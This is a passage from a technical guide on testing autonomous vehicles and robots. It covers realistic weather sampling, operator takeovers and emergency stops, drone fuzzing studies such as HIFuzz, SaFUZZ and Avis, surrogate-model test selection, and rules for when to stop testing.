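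The practical limit is stricter for a whole sea state, because its highest waves are well above the significant height. As a rough rule, the significant height rarely exceeds one-fifteenth of the wavelength at the peak period. If a tester draws heights evenly between 0 and 6 m and periods evenly between 3 and 15 seconds, about 18% of the seas break this rule. These are the steepest seas in the sample, so they may cause a much larger share of the failures, and developers could spend weeks on problems that ships are unlikely to meet.

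Menges and Rasheed note that waves travel in roughly the same direction as the wind, because the wind affects them. After a day of strong wind, the open sea cannot be flat, though a sheltered harbour can. Long swell from a distant storm may also arrive on a calm day or from a different direction than the local wind. A rule that always ties the waves to the local wind would therefore remove real cases along with impossible ones.

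In Patil and colleagues' simulator, one setting controls both wave height and period. This can prevent impossible pairs, but it also prevents a tester from changing the period while keeping the height fixed, which is necessary when searching for a dangerous encounter frequency. A better method is to sample complete buoy records, each containing the wind, wave height, period and direction measured at the same time. Where there are too few records, the tester can draw the wind first, then a height plausible for that wind and stretch of water, and then a period plausible for that height, with swell as a separate set of waves.

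## Rare operator events

Most autonomous vehicles still have an operator, such as a safety driver, a remote pilot or someone in a control room who watches several machines. Operators rarely step in, so a vehicle can complete months of trials before anyone presses its stop button during a turn. Testers therefore create such events on purpose.

| Event | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing takeover | A car alerts its driver, who is looking at a phone | Does the car slow down or stop by itself? |
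| Wrong or contradictory command | One operator sends a drone home while another tells it to hover | Which command wins, and can both operators tell? |
| Mode switch at a bad moment | A pilot switches to manual flight during a steep climb | Does the drone stay under control? |
| Changed mission | An operator moves a ship's destination while it is avoiding another vessel | Does the ship keep clear and drop the old destination? |
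| Emergency stop | Someone stops a robot that is holding a heavy load | Does the robot stop without dropping the load? |
| Lost control link | A drone flies behind a hill and loses its radio signal | What does it do, and what happens when the signal returns? |

*HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight in which one of the team's drones crossed its geofence (a virtual boundary) and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not set what the drone should do if it crossed the boundary, had left the throttle in the wrong position, and reacted too late.

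In other cases the operator gives a sensible command at an awkward moment. A later paper from the same group, *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026), reports that a search-and-rescue drone ignored pilots' attempts to take control early in takeoff. Designers can often prevent an operator's mistake by removing the step where it happens, but when a sensible command fails, they have to change how the software handles it.

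### Type, state and timing

To repeat an event, a tester needs to specify its type, the vehicle's state when it happens, its timing within that state, and the operator's reaction time if the operator is responding to something. HIFuzz, a method for testing how people interact with small drones, also specifies the operator's role and device, such as a handheld controller or a screen.

The takeoff fault shows why state and timing matter. SaFUZZ, the tool in the 2026 paper, waited until a simulated drone began to take off. After a delay, SaFUZZ switched the drone to a mode in which it should abandon its mission and hover. The team ran the test 20 times for each range of delays.

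| Delay | Runs in which the switch failed |
|---|---|
| 0.05–1 s | 100% |
| 1–5 s | 65% |
| 5–10 s | 0% |

The drone changes flight mode partway through takeoff, and it accepted the pilot's switch only after that change. If SaFUZZ spread the delays evenly and the change always came at the same moment, it came about 3.6 seconds into takeoff (1 + 0.65 × 4). Pooling all 60 runs would give a 55% failure rate and make a predictable fault look random.

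Lost-link tests also depend on timing. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, a drone's mission software reacts after 20 seconds without a signal, and its flight controller reacts after 60. At 10 m/s, the drone flies 200 m before the mission software reacts and 600 m before the flight controller does. A tester could cut the link for 19, 21, 59 and 61 seconds to check both sides of each limit, and could also restore it just as the drone turns for home.

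### What a slow takeover costs

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s alerts its driver to an obstacle 80 m ahead. The car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, and braking at 6 m/s² stops it in about 19 m.

| Reaction time | Travel before the driver acts | Total stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 30 m | 49 m | Stops in time |
| 6 s | 90 m | 109 m | Hits the obstacle |

The extra 4 seconds add 60 m of travel before the driver acts. The longest reaction time that avoids a collision is about 4.1 seconds.

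The result changes if the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it sounds the alert. It then travels only 54 m in the 6 seconds before the driver takes over and has slowed to 3 m/s by that point, so it easily stops in time. A late-takeover test therefore measures the car's own response as well as the driver's.

Real reaction times vary widely. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when the situation was not urgent. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels about 29 to 386 m in that time.

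It is also hard to say when a takeover begins. Wang and Zhou analysed recordings from cars with systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. A tester who starts timing when the system switches off would miss this earlier action.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. This is partly because they selected cases in which the gap was already closing, and the time to collision usually keeps falling until the brakes take effect. The result is a reason to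 simulate gradual braking after a takeover, but does not show that taking over made the drive more dangerous.

### Requests at the wrong moment

An operator's command often passes through several layers of software before it reaches the motors. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues tested the lowest layer, which controls a robot's hardware at the request of programs above it.

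The programs can send a request at any time, even when carrying it out would be dangerous, such as a request to drive fast while the robot's arm is extended. The team calls such a request untimely because the robot is in the wrong state for it, though every value in the message may be valid. The control layer can reject the request, queue it, or change the robot's state first, for example by stopping another activity.

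Powell and colleagues define five types of safety rule for two activities, x and y:

- **Precondition:** x may start only if a stated condition is true.
- **Excluded start:** x may not start while y is running.
- **Excluded execution:** a request for y stops x.
- **Exclusion:** x may not start while y is running, and a request for y stops x.
- **Mutual exclusion:** x and y may never run together. Designers decide whether the running activity or the newer request takes priority.

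The choice of priority under mutual exclusion also determines what happens when two operators send contradictory commands.

The team wrote a normal mission for a planetary rover called Dala, then made 300 altered versions by randomly deleting, adding or reordering requests. Seven would not run. The team ran the other 293 on a simulated rover with three versions of the control layer. A program checked the logs against 21 safety rules and classified each response by whether the request was dangerous and whether the layer intervened.

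| | Layer intervened | Layer did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Request would break the rule | Correct (true positive) | Missed danger (false negative) |
| Request was safe | Needless intervention (false positive) | Correct (true negative) |

The program had separate labels for requests blocked under a different rule and for logs that ended before a verdict was possible. The team also counted runs where the software hung.

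| Version of the control layer | Dangerous requests handled correctly | Same, for rules on the order of activities | Same, for activities that must not overlap | Runs with a hang or apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenoM, well established | 93.1% | 0% | 0% | 76 |
| BIP-A, an early alternative | 96.3% | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| BIP-B, a later version of BIP-A | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% | 12 |

GenoM had an overall figure of 93.1% but no protection for two groups of rules. The tests revealed that BIP-A's developers had accidentally left out the part that was supposed to enforce the rules on order. BIP-A also hung in 42 runs, compared with one for BIP-B.

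Some apparent errors came from the test itself. Powell and colleagues examined the 11 runs in which BIP-B seemed to miss a danger and concluded that it had responded correctly every time. They could see only the messages entering and leaving the layer. If an activity ended just before a new request arrived but the message reporting its end came out just after, the log showed an overlap that never happened. The same delay could hide a real overlap, and a tester would have no reason to inspect a log that looked normal.

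All the requests in this study came from software clients, not people. The findings about missing protection still apply to human operators if their commands pass through the same layer, because the layer has to block a dangerous request whoever sent it. The error rates do not apply to human operators, because people don't delete and reorder commands at random. A person may press a button again when nothing seems to happen, or assume after a rejection that the controller is broken. Testers need human participants to study these reactions. Rejecting a command can also be dangerous if the operator was trying to avoid a collision.

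### HIFuzz

HIFuzz brings people in gradually. It adapts fuzzing, a method in which a program tests software with large numbers of varied inputs, and has three levels:

1. A program plays the pilot of a simulated drone. When the drone reaches a chosen state, the program changes the flight mode, moves the throttle or stops the motors.
2. People fly the simulated drone with a real handheld controller, while a phone app tells them what to do and when.
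3. After a safety review, people repeat selected tests with a real drone.

Chambers and colleagues ran 700 tests at the first level, out of about 160,000 possible combinations of settings. They sorted the results into nine groups and chose 29 tests for two researchers to repeat at the second level. Four reviewers judged 19 of these problematic and 10 acceptable, after initially disagreeing about 12. The team had looked for abnormal and borderline cases, so 19 out of 29 does not indicate how often problems occur in normal use.

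In three of the 29 tests, the pilot pressed the switch that is supposed to stop the motors. One drone landed immediately, as intended. Another flew back to its launch point, and the third crashed after the pilot and the autopilot issued conflicting commands. The reviewers also counted the return flight as a problem, because the drone had not done what the pilot expected.

In another test, the pilot followed an instruction to switch to a less automated mode while the drone was climbing. The drone kept going and reached a height of 377 m, more than 550 m away, before the tester ordered it to land.

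The throttle problem is the clearest example of why the team needed to test with real pilots. The flight controller required the throttle to be fully down before takeoff, but a pilot who takes over in the air needs it in neutral, or the drone may drop. Pilots therefore had to move it during takeoff while supervising several drones. Tests with a simulated pilot could show what happened when the throttle was in the wrong position. In field tests, real pilots almost always remembered to move it but often left it slightly out of place, which they blamed on stress and workload. The team concluded that a reminder would not be enough and reprogrammed the takeoff so that the throttle could stay in neutral.

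The evidence from human participants is still limited. The team had completed only one test at the third level. The two researchers in the simulator knew the system, and the app told them when to act, so the tests provide little information about how a surprised pilot would react.

Chambers and colleagues used SaFUZZ to run 11,160 tests with simulated pilots and found eight faults that the drone system's lead architect confirmed. In one, a drone was returning home after crossing its geofence and did not respond to the pilot's attempt to take over until it had landed. In another, a drone resumed automatic flight with an old target position and flew jerkily.

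The developers had found only one of the eight faults during 18 months of ordinary development, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is good evidence that ordinary testing can miss such faults. But SaFUZZ came from the research group that built the drone system, and outsiders might have found fewer.

### Tests with supervising operators

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes operators who must approve the system's decisions from those who monitor it and step in only when necessary. When the operator only monitors the system, testers should check whether the system detects a problem and raises an alert, and whether the operator then responds effectively. If the system raises an alert for 90% of problems and the operator handles 90% of those alerts in time, together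 they handle only 81% of the problems.

The Department of Defense wants tests with and without human involvement, including cases where the system expects an operator to intervene and nobody does. It also wants testers to examine transitions between levels of human control, and to account for stress, workload and fatigue when they measure team performance.

To find hazards before a test, the guidebook recommends an analysis that looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. For a robot's emergency stop, they might be:

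- nobody presses the button when the robot is about to hit someone
- someone presses it when stopping is dangerous, such as on a railway crossing
- someone presses it too late
- someone releases it too soon

The guidebook describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas in which experts used this method before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the required safety reviews, the experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software. The findings led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. According to the guidebook, the quality of the results depends heavily on who does the analysis.

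It also warns that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how well people perform in complex situations. A missile defence operator, for example, may have too little time to judge an alert and simply trust the system. If every alert in a test is correct, an operator who approves everything without thinking gets a perfect score, so tests should include some false alerts.

### Event rates and simulated operators

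Accident reports are a poor guide to how often these events occur. Chambers and colleagues cite studies in which human error contributed to 65% to 85% of reported accidents in drones and similar systems. These figures are shares of accidents, not the chance of a mistake on a given flight. The reports leave out mistakes that did no harm, and investigators may blame the operator when the design made the mistake likely.

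Wang and Zhou collected driving records of 16,446 takeovers but kept only 6,206 for their main analysis, largely because drivers often take over just to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Counting every takeover as a sign of trouble would greatly exaggerate how often trouble occurs. The dataset also omits cases where a driver should have taken over but did not, because it includes only moments when the system switched off.

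The rate of late responses also depends on driving conditions. Suppose a car requests help on one drive in 1,000 and drivers respond late one time in 20. If late responses are unrelated to when requests occur, a late response to a request occurs on one drive in 20,000. But if most requests occur in fog at night, when drivers respond late one time in four, the rate is closer to one drive in 4,000. A simulator that draws reaction times at random, regardless of conditions, would underestimate this rate.

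A more basic weakness of simulated operators is that they do only what their programmers thought of. A program might wait 3 seconds and then brake hard. Wang and Zhou cite evidence that real drivers have no fixed reaction time, and that their braking time depends on how quickly the vehicle ahead seems to grow in their view. A program with a fixed delay could therefore react too slowly in an emergency and too quickly when the danger develops gradually. It would also never misread an alert unless someone programmed it to.

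Trials with people can reveal such behaviour, but they are too small to measure rare events. Participants who know they are in a test may also pay more attention than they would on an ordinary drive.

Testers can use simulated operators to find which reaction times are dangerous, then study people in those situations. For the car approaching an obstacle, the simulation gives a limit of 4.1 seconds, and a trial can show how many drivers exceed it and what they were doing at the time. Testers can then run the simulation with the measured times, including the slowest ones, because using only the average of 3 seconds would suggest that every driver stops in time.

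## Exploratory testing and choosing the next test

In exploratory testing, the tester uses earlier results to choose each new test. For example, if the tester finds that a car hits an obstacle when its driver takes longer than about 4 seconds to react, the most useful next tests are probably those with reaction times close to 4 seconds. People can choose the tests by hand, and in simulation a program can do much of this for them.

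### Exploring by hand

Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, describe manual exploratory testing as creative and based on experience, with no test cases designed in advance. Testers often work in sessions, each with a goal, a time limit and written notes. Suppose a tester has 90 minutes to find out how a delivery robot copes when its lidar briefly stops sending data. The notes might begin like this:

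| Test | What happened | Idea for the next test |
|---|---|---|
| No lidar data for 1 s on a straight path | Robot slowed down, then carried on | Try the same gap during a turn |
| No data for 1 s during a left turn | Robot stopped, facing 20 degrees off its path | Try a shorter gap |
| No data for 0.3 s during a left turn | Robot turned too far and kept driving | Put a foam obstacle on that side |

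The 0.3-second gap did more harm than the 1-second gap because it was too short to make the robot stop. A tester who had planned every test in advance might have tried only longer gaps on a straight path.

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2012), in *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, recorded 12 sessions in which testers thought aloud. The testers used their knowledge to recognise failures as well as to design tests, and they found some failures incidentally. The value of a session therefore depends heavily on what the tester knows. Someone who doesn't know how accurately the delivery robot should turn might watch it overshoot without recording a failure.

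Many practitioners claim that exploring is more efficient than working through detailed test cases. Researchers have examined this claim in controlled experiments with 51 students (*Are Test Cases Needed?*) and, across four experiments, with 24 practitioners and 46 students (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014, *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*). Such comparisons depend on how the researchers count time. If a tester spends seven hours writing test cases and one hour running them, and finds eight defects, the rate is eight per hour of running but one per hour of total work. The comparisons also depend on what counts as exploring. DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a practitioner's critique of an earlier experiment, treats exploration as an approach to testing rather than a technique. On that view, a tester who leaves the script to follow up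 something odd is also exploring.

The experiments used ordinary software, so they are weak evidence about robots. Someone testing a text editor can try an idea in seconds and undo it, but a robot may need ten minutes to return to its starting point and may behave differently the next time.

### Field tests of a disinfection robot

Evidence from real robots is mostly descriptive. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger studied ten months of tests at Kelo, a small company that was turning a prototype disinfection robot into a product. The robot carries six ultraviolet lamps that can harm people, so it has to detect anyone nearby and switch the lamps off.

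Two or three times a week, the developers held exploratory sessions without a formal plan. One developer tried to break the robot, for example by adding difficult waypoints to its routes. When something unexpected happened, the team improvised new tests. It then added the relevant edge cases to its endurance tests, which each took a full week and followed written procedures.

The engineers also used what they already knew to choose the endurance tests. For person detection, they listed several sensor configurations and distances of up to 10 m. For each combination, they marked whether they were confident the robot would detect a person, confident it would fail, or unsure. They then focused on the uncertain combinations and the ones next to them, because these would show where the robot could operate safely.

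Ortega and colleagues conclude that the exploratory sessions helped find corner cases that the risk assessment could have missed. They did not compare the sessions with scripted tests of the same robot, so the study can't show how many of these cases scripted tests would have found. The sessions were also hard to document. The developers tried more variations than their procedures listed, and the researchers had to leave 238 recordings out of their analysis because nothing explicitly linked them to a particular test. The company had built a tool for keeping such records, but filling it in by hand took too long for a small team. Ortega and colleagues recommend automating this work.

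### The automated loop

In simulation, a program can take over the routine part of exploration:

1. It runs a few tests spread across the conditions of interest.
2. It scores each run by its requirement margin (negative means a failure).
3. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the margins of tests it has not yet run.
4. It uses the predictions to choose the next test, runs that test and updates the model.
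5. It repeats step 4 until a stopping rule applies.

The surrogate saves time because it makes each prediction in a fraction of a second. Trying every combination of five conditions with ten values each would take 100,000 simulations, or 69 days at a minute per run.

In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype loop for testing ships. One program sets the positions, courses and speeds of the other vessels, an automated oracle judges each simulated voyage, and a search program aims new scenarios at areas where the ship did badly. A human tester still configures and monitors the process, spot-checks the results and adds tests based on known accidents, edge cases or weaknesses seen earlier.

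The DNV team argues that testers need this hands-on work to understand a system well enough to judge whether to trust it. The paper is a discussion and reports no experiment. The argument is most convincing for the collision rules, where terms such as "good seamanship" are hard to turn into a formula. An experienced navigator may notice that a manoeuvre with an ample safety margin would still alarm the other captain.

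### How a Gaussian process predicts an untried test

A common surrogate model is the Gaussian process. For each untried test, it gives a normal distribution of possible margins, with a mean μ (the best estimate) and a standard deviation σ (the uncertainty). It assumes that tests with similar settings have similar margins. A usual formula for the correlation between two tests whose settings differ by d is

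ρ = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Suppose that before any test, the tester expects a margin of m with an uncertainty of s. After one run with a margin of y, the prediction for another test is

μ = m + ρ(y − m)
σ = s√(1 − ρ²)

For example, suppose a ship's expected margin is 20 m with an uncertainty of 10 m, and ℓ is 2 m/s of wind speed. The program runs one test in a 10 m/s wind and gets a margin of 4 m.

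| Wind | Correlation with the test | Predicted margin | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 | 4 m | 0 m |
| 11 m/s | 0.88 | 5.9 m | 4.7 m |
| 12 m/s | 0.61 | 10.3 m | 8.0 m |
| 14 m/s | 0.14 | 17.8 m | 9.9 m |

Near the tested wind speed, the model's prediction is based on the test result. At 14 m/s, the prediction is almost the same as the original guess, because a test in a much lighter wind provides little information about conditions at that speed.

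With several runs, the formulas become

μ = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)
σ² = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y is the list of margins measured so far, K is a table of covariances (s² times ρ) between the tests already run, and k lists the covariances between those tests and the new one. The inverse K⁻¹ prevents double counting. For example, two runs at 10.0 and 10.1 m/s give nearly the same information, so together they count for little more than one.

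The program usually estimates ℓ and s from the test results. If its estimate of ℓ is too large, each test will count as evidence about a wider range of settings than it should, and the calculated uncertainties will be too small.

### Choosing one test

Suppose the model predicts a margin of 8 m with an uncertainty of 1 m for a head-on encounter, and 10 m with an uncertainty of 6 m for a crossing. A simple rule is to run the test with the lowest value of μ − 2σ:

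- head-on: 8 − 2 × 1 = 6
- crossing: 10 − 2 × 6 = −2

The program runs the crossing test because the ship could plausibly fail it, even though the predicted margin is higher than in the head-on encounter. The model's predicted chance of a negative margin is about 5% in the crossing and practically zero in the head-on encounter.

If the crossing produces a margin of 9 m, its uncertainty falls to nearly zero and its score rises to about 9. The head-on encounter, still at 6, is then the better choice. If the crossing produces a margin of −3 m, the program has found a failure.

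The tester can choose a factor other than 2. With a factor of 0, the program always runs the test with the lowest prediction, so it may keep testing one known weak spot and never try conditions unlike those it has already tested. With a very large factor, it runs the test with the most uncertain prediction, even if the ship is unlikely to fail there. In this example, the program chooses the crossing for any factor above 0.4.

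*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* applied such a loop to the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. The search favoured encounters with low predicted margins or high uncertainty, and stopped when a voyage violated a requirement or when the model covered the whole range of encounters to a chosen level of confidence. According to the study, the method verified requirements in a feasible time and found failures that would be difficult to detect by hand or by brute force. The study reasonably calls the method promising, based on results from one vessel.

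If μ − 2σ is positive for every encounter, the model puts the chance of failure in any one of them below about 2.3%, but the chance of at least one failure among thousands of encounters can be much higher. Confidence in the result also depends on the model's assumption that similar tests have similar margins, which may not hold for collision avoidance. Suppose a ship passes safely behind another vessel that approaches from 38 degrees, and safely ahead of one that approaches from 44 degrees, with margins of about 60 m. Between 41 and 42 degrees, its software keeps switching between the two manoeuvres, and the margin drops to −5 m. A model with an ℓ of 10 degrees would predict a margin of about 60 m there, with little uncertainty, giving the program no basis for choosing a test at those angles.

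### Searching for the boundary

A search for the lowest margin tends to end deep inside the failure region. Suppose a model predicts that a ship will miss its requirement by 30 m in a gale (uncertainty 2 m) and meet it by 1 m in a strong breeze (uncertainty 3 m). The rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from the predicted margin, which gives −34 m for the gale and −5 m for the breeze. The program therefore tests the ship in the gale, where it is almost certain to fail. A developer who wants to know where failures begin would learn more from a test in the breeze.

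In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) searched for performance boundaries, where a small change in the test leads to a large change in the vehicle's behaviour. His algorithms are the core of the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which naval test facilities used to find conditions that make uncrewed underwater vehicles behave unsafely.

In a simple example, a vehicle has to reach a goal and then a recovery point, and the tester varies only the position of one obstacle. The vehicle can reach both points, only the goal, only the recovery point, or neither. RAPT runs a batch of simulations and uses the results to choose new obstacle positions. It then groups the runs by outcome and ranks them by their distance from a boundary between outcomes. The user gets pairs of very similar scenarios with different outcomes. If moving the obstacle by 2 m turns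 a success into a failure, a developer can compare the two logs and look for where they diverge.

On an artificial problem with two settings, the surrogate model predicted the boundaries only vaguely after 50 runs but much more sharply after 550. Few teams could do 550 runs in the water, so Mullins used simulations to choose tests for a real vehicle at the Keyport naval test facility. The chosen boundaries included those for entering a no-go area, giving up on a waypoint and aborting the mission.

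Active learning means choosing the data from which a model will learn most. It suits field robots because each run is expensive. A team with time for ten runs can place five on each side of the boundary where its simulator predicts the vehicle's behaviour will change. If the real vehicle's behaviour changes somewhere else, the team also learns something about the simulator's errors.

### Failing sensors when the flight mode changes

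Testers can also use their knowledge of how the software works to guide a search. Drone software has separate modes for tasks such as takeoff, waypoint flight and landing, and the right response to a failed sensor may differ between them. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that concentrates on the moments when a drone changes mode.

For example, one fault they found occurred when a drone's inertial unit failed less than 2 m above the ground, as the drone was about to land. The software detected the failure and tried to fly home using satellite positioning, which is the right response at normal heights. But satellite positioning measures height too imprecisely for a large climb from so close to the ground, and the drone crashed. Finishing the landing would have been safer.

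A tester is unlikely to hit that moment by chance. A drone with seven sensors has 127 possible combinations of failed sensors (2⁷ − 1). If the software reads its sensors 1,000 times a second, there are about 127,000 possible tests for each second of flight. The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. Avis took an hour to trigger the fault, while Taylor and colleagues estimate that random testing would need nearly 10 hours to have a 98% chance of doing so.

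Avis first flies the mission without faults and records when the mode changes. It then repeats the flight, failing each combination of sensors at each change. If the drone handles the failures, Avis adds more at later mode changes. It shifts the failures to slightly later times only after it has covered all the changes.

The team tested two widely used drone programs, ArduPilot and PX4, and compared Avis with three other methods. Random testing picked sensor readings and failures by chance. The Bayesian method used machine learning to predict which failures would be dangerous. A hybrid combined those predictions with Avis's search order. Each method ran for two hours on each of two missions. The table shows how many unsafe situations each method found.

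| Method | Takeoff | Manual flight | Waypoint flight | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avis | 60 | 37 | 44 | 24 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 32 | 35 | 1 |
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

(The paper gives the hybrid's total as 70, although these figures add up to 72.)

Most of Avis's lead over the hybrid came from takeoff and landing, where Avis found 84 unsafe situations and the hybrid found 5. In manual and waypoint flight, Avis found 81 and the hybrid found 67. The hybrid predicted poorly for modes that took up little of the flight, probably because it had few examples to learn from.

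Random testing beat the Bayesian method, but this result is less informative. The Bayesian method needed about 10 seconds to assess each possible failure and worked through neighbouring moments one by one, so in two hours it did not cover even one second of flight. The result shows that slow guidance can be worse than none, but the predictions worked much better with a different search order.

Avis found ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers had confirmed. The hybrid found four of the ten. When the team put five old bugs back into the software, Avis found all of them, each within 21 simulations. The hybrid found two of the five, including one in 3 simulations that took Avis 21. The other methods found none.

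Avis simulated only complete failures, in which a sensor stops sending data, the software registers the failure and the sensor never recovers. The missions had no bad weather. The team had earlier reviewed 44 reported sensor bugs and judged only 47% of them reproducible with default hardware and surroundings, so this set-up could miss many of the rest.

### Does guidance beat random testing?

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, found almost no benefit from guiding the choice of tests. Their simulated car had to find a target on a small road network without hitting parked or moving cars. They described each map by three distances, including the one from the car's starting point to the target. They divided each distance into six levels, which gave 6³ = 216 kinds of map. The guided method generated maps at random but ran only those of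 a kind not yet tested, whereas the random method ran every map.

They put seven faults into the car's software, one at a time, and gave both methods the same computing time. They repeated the comparison five times.

| Average per repetition | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Kinds of map covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults revealed by an average map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
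| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

Maps from the guided method were slightly more likely to reveal every fault (27% of 170, compared with 20% of 218 for the random method). But the random method ran more maps in the same time, so the two methods produced similar numbers of maps that revealed every fault, about 46 for guided and 44 for random. In a further experiment, coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the share of runs that revealed a fault.

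Hawkins and Alexander had expected the guided method to do better and looked for reasons. They had chosen seeded faults that were easy to trigger, because the car's unintended faults caused an accident in about a third of runs and would have hidden subtler ones. Some of those accidents were probably credited to seeded faults that hadn't caused them. The guided method had its largest advantage, 16 percentage points, on two faults that appear only during overtaking. The guided maps had longer routes, which give the car more chances to overtake. They suggest that guidance would help more with mature software, where the remaining faults are harder to find.

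That explanation fits the results for Avis, where unsafe situations were rare and random testing did badly. If 5% of tests fail, 59 random tests have a 95% chance of including a failure, so a clever search can save few tests. If one test in 10,000 fails, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 random tests.

The York method also never used its test results, such as whether the car had crashed. It checked whether a kind of map was new. The study is therefore evidence about variety, and only indirectly about searches that use low margins to guide later tests.

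Such searches need results that change gradually as the inputs approach a failure. A ship's margin often shrinks gradually as the wind rises, so a low margin leads the program to try stronger wind. The NaN that disabled a robot's speed limit can't be found this way. Speeds of 4.8 and 4.9 metres per second produce normal behaviour, and neither result gives the program a reason to try a value that is not a number. For faults like this, choosing tests from a dictionary of awkward values works better than using a surrogate model.

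### Runs that do not repeat

If the same test can give different results, a program should still allow for some uncertainty after one run. A Gaussian process can do this by including a term for run-to-run noise. With an initial uncertainty of 10 m and noise with a standard deviation of 3 m, one run reduces the uncertainty of the average margin at that setting to about 2.9 m, and four runs reduce it to about 1.5 m. The program can then compare the value of repeating a test with that of running a new one.

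Noise can mislead a search for the lowest margin. Suppose a ship's margin averages 5 m at every setting, with the same 3 m of noise. In 100 runs at different settings, the lowest margin will typically be about −2.5 m. That run is a real failure, but its settings are no worse than the others, so a developer who studies them for a cause will find none. Repeating the run a few times at the same settings would show this.

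Mullins tested his search on artificial problems with two kinds of noise. The first made outcomes uncertain only near a boundary. This can help a search, because a vehicle's results vary most when it succeeds half the time, so disagreement between repeated runs is a sign that a boundary is close. The second made some runs come out wrong anywhere in the test space, which can create apparent boundaries where none exist. His simulated underwater vehicle also gave very different results in repeated runs of one scenario, because small errors in its estimated position caused large changes in when it decided to return home.

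In simulation, a tester can make many runs repeatable by saving the random seeds. Hawkins and Alexander used one seed for the map and another for the random choices during the drive, so they could repeat a drive exactly or keep the map and vary the traffic. Avis records when each sensor failed relative to the nearest mode change. If a drone takes off half a second later in the replay, the failure also comes half a second later, in the same part of the flight.

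### Many copies of one failure

A search that rewards failure will often keep finding slight variations of the first failure it found. If a ship fails when another vessel approaches at 12.0 m/s from 40 degrees, it will probably also fail at 12.1 m/s from 41 degrees. Developers mostly need the number of separate causes, but Avis's total of 165 is a count of unsafe situations, and each bug can produce several.

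Avis skips some tests to avoid duplicates. If losing satellite positioning at a certain moment causes a crash, Avis doesn't test the loss of positioning and the compass together at that moment. It also treats backup sensors of the same type as interchangeable, which reduces the failure cases for a drone with three compasses from 21 to 5. These shortcuts can hide faults, because losing positioning and the compass together might cause a crash for a different reason. Once the developers fix the first bug, they need to run the skipped tests.

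Another way to choose the next test is to reward variety. Hickey and Vlahopoulos, in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most successful tests, combines their settings and makes small random changes. Their test vehicle followed another in a convoy while the tests blocked its satellite positioning, shifted the reported position or made it drift. The algorithm favoured severe failures, tests unlike earlier ones and an even spread across types of failure, such as leaving a large gap in the convoy or straying from the path.

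By the last round, a shift of as little as 1.1 m combined with a drift of 0.1 m/s was enough to cause a failure. Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that the method found many more failure-causing conditions than random injection. That is encouraging, but several of those conditions may expose the same weakness in how the vehicle handles a drifting position.

### When to stop

Ortega and colleagues list how much testing is enough as one of the problems their field study left open. Several rules for when to stop are possible, and each has a weakness.

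| Stop when | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The time or money runs out | The budget has no connection with the faults that remain |
| A test fails | One failure reveals one fault, and there may be others |
| Every kind of situation has had a test | In the York study, coverage was only weakly linked to finding faults |
| The last 200 tests revealed nothing new | The search may be stuck in one area |
| The surrogate model predicts a safe margin everywhere | The model may be wrong |

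A tester can check the surrogate model by reserving part of the test budget for tests chosen at random rather than by the search. Before each one, the model predicts a range of μ ± 2σ for the result. If the model is well calibrated, about one result in 20 should fall outside its range. If six in 20 do, the model is overconfident, and the tester should not rely on it to decide when to stop testing.

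Vasanthan and colleagues describe the aim of testing as reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Some situations will arise within months of a ship entering service, and others perhaps once in 100 years. As developers fix the failures in common situations, they test rarer ones, until the risk from those still untested is small enough to accept. Testers cannot use a search for low margins to decide when to stop, because it ignores how often each situation occurs.

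Software updates complicate the decision. Vasanthan and colleagues expect autonomous ships to receive updates throughout their lives, and note that current rules do not explicitly require additional software testing after a change. A surrogate model fitted before an update describes the old software. It is still sensible to start by rerunning the cases where the model gives the lowest margins, since a few hours of reruns may show whether the update has made a known weakness worse. The tester needs new runs across the rest of the range before relying on the model there again.

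## Finding the most likely failures and estimating their rate

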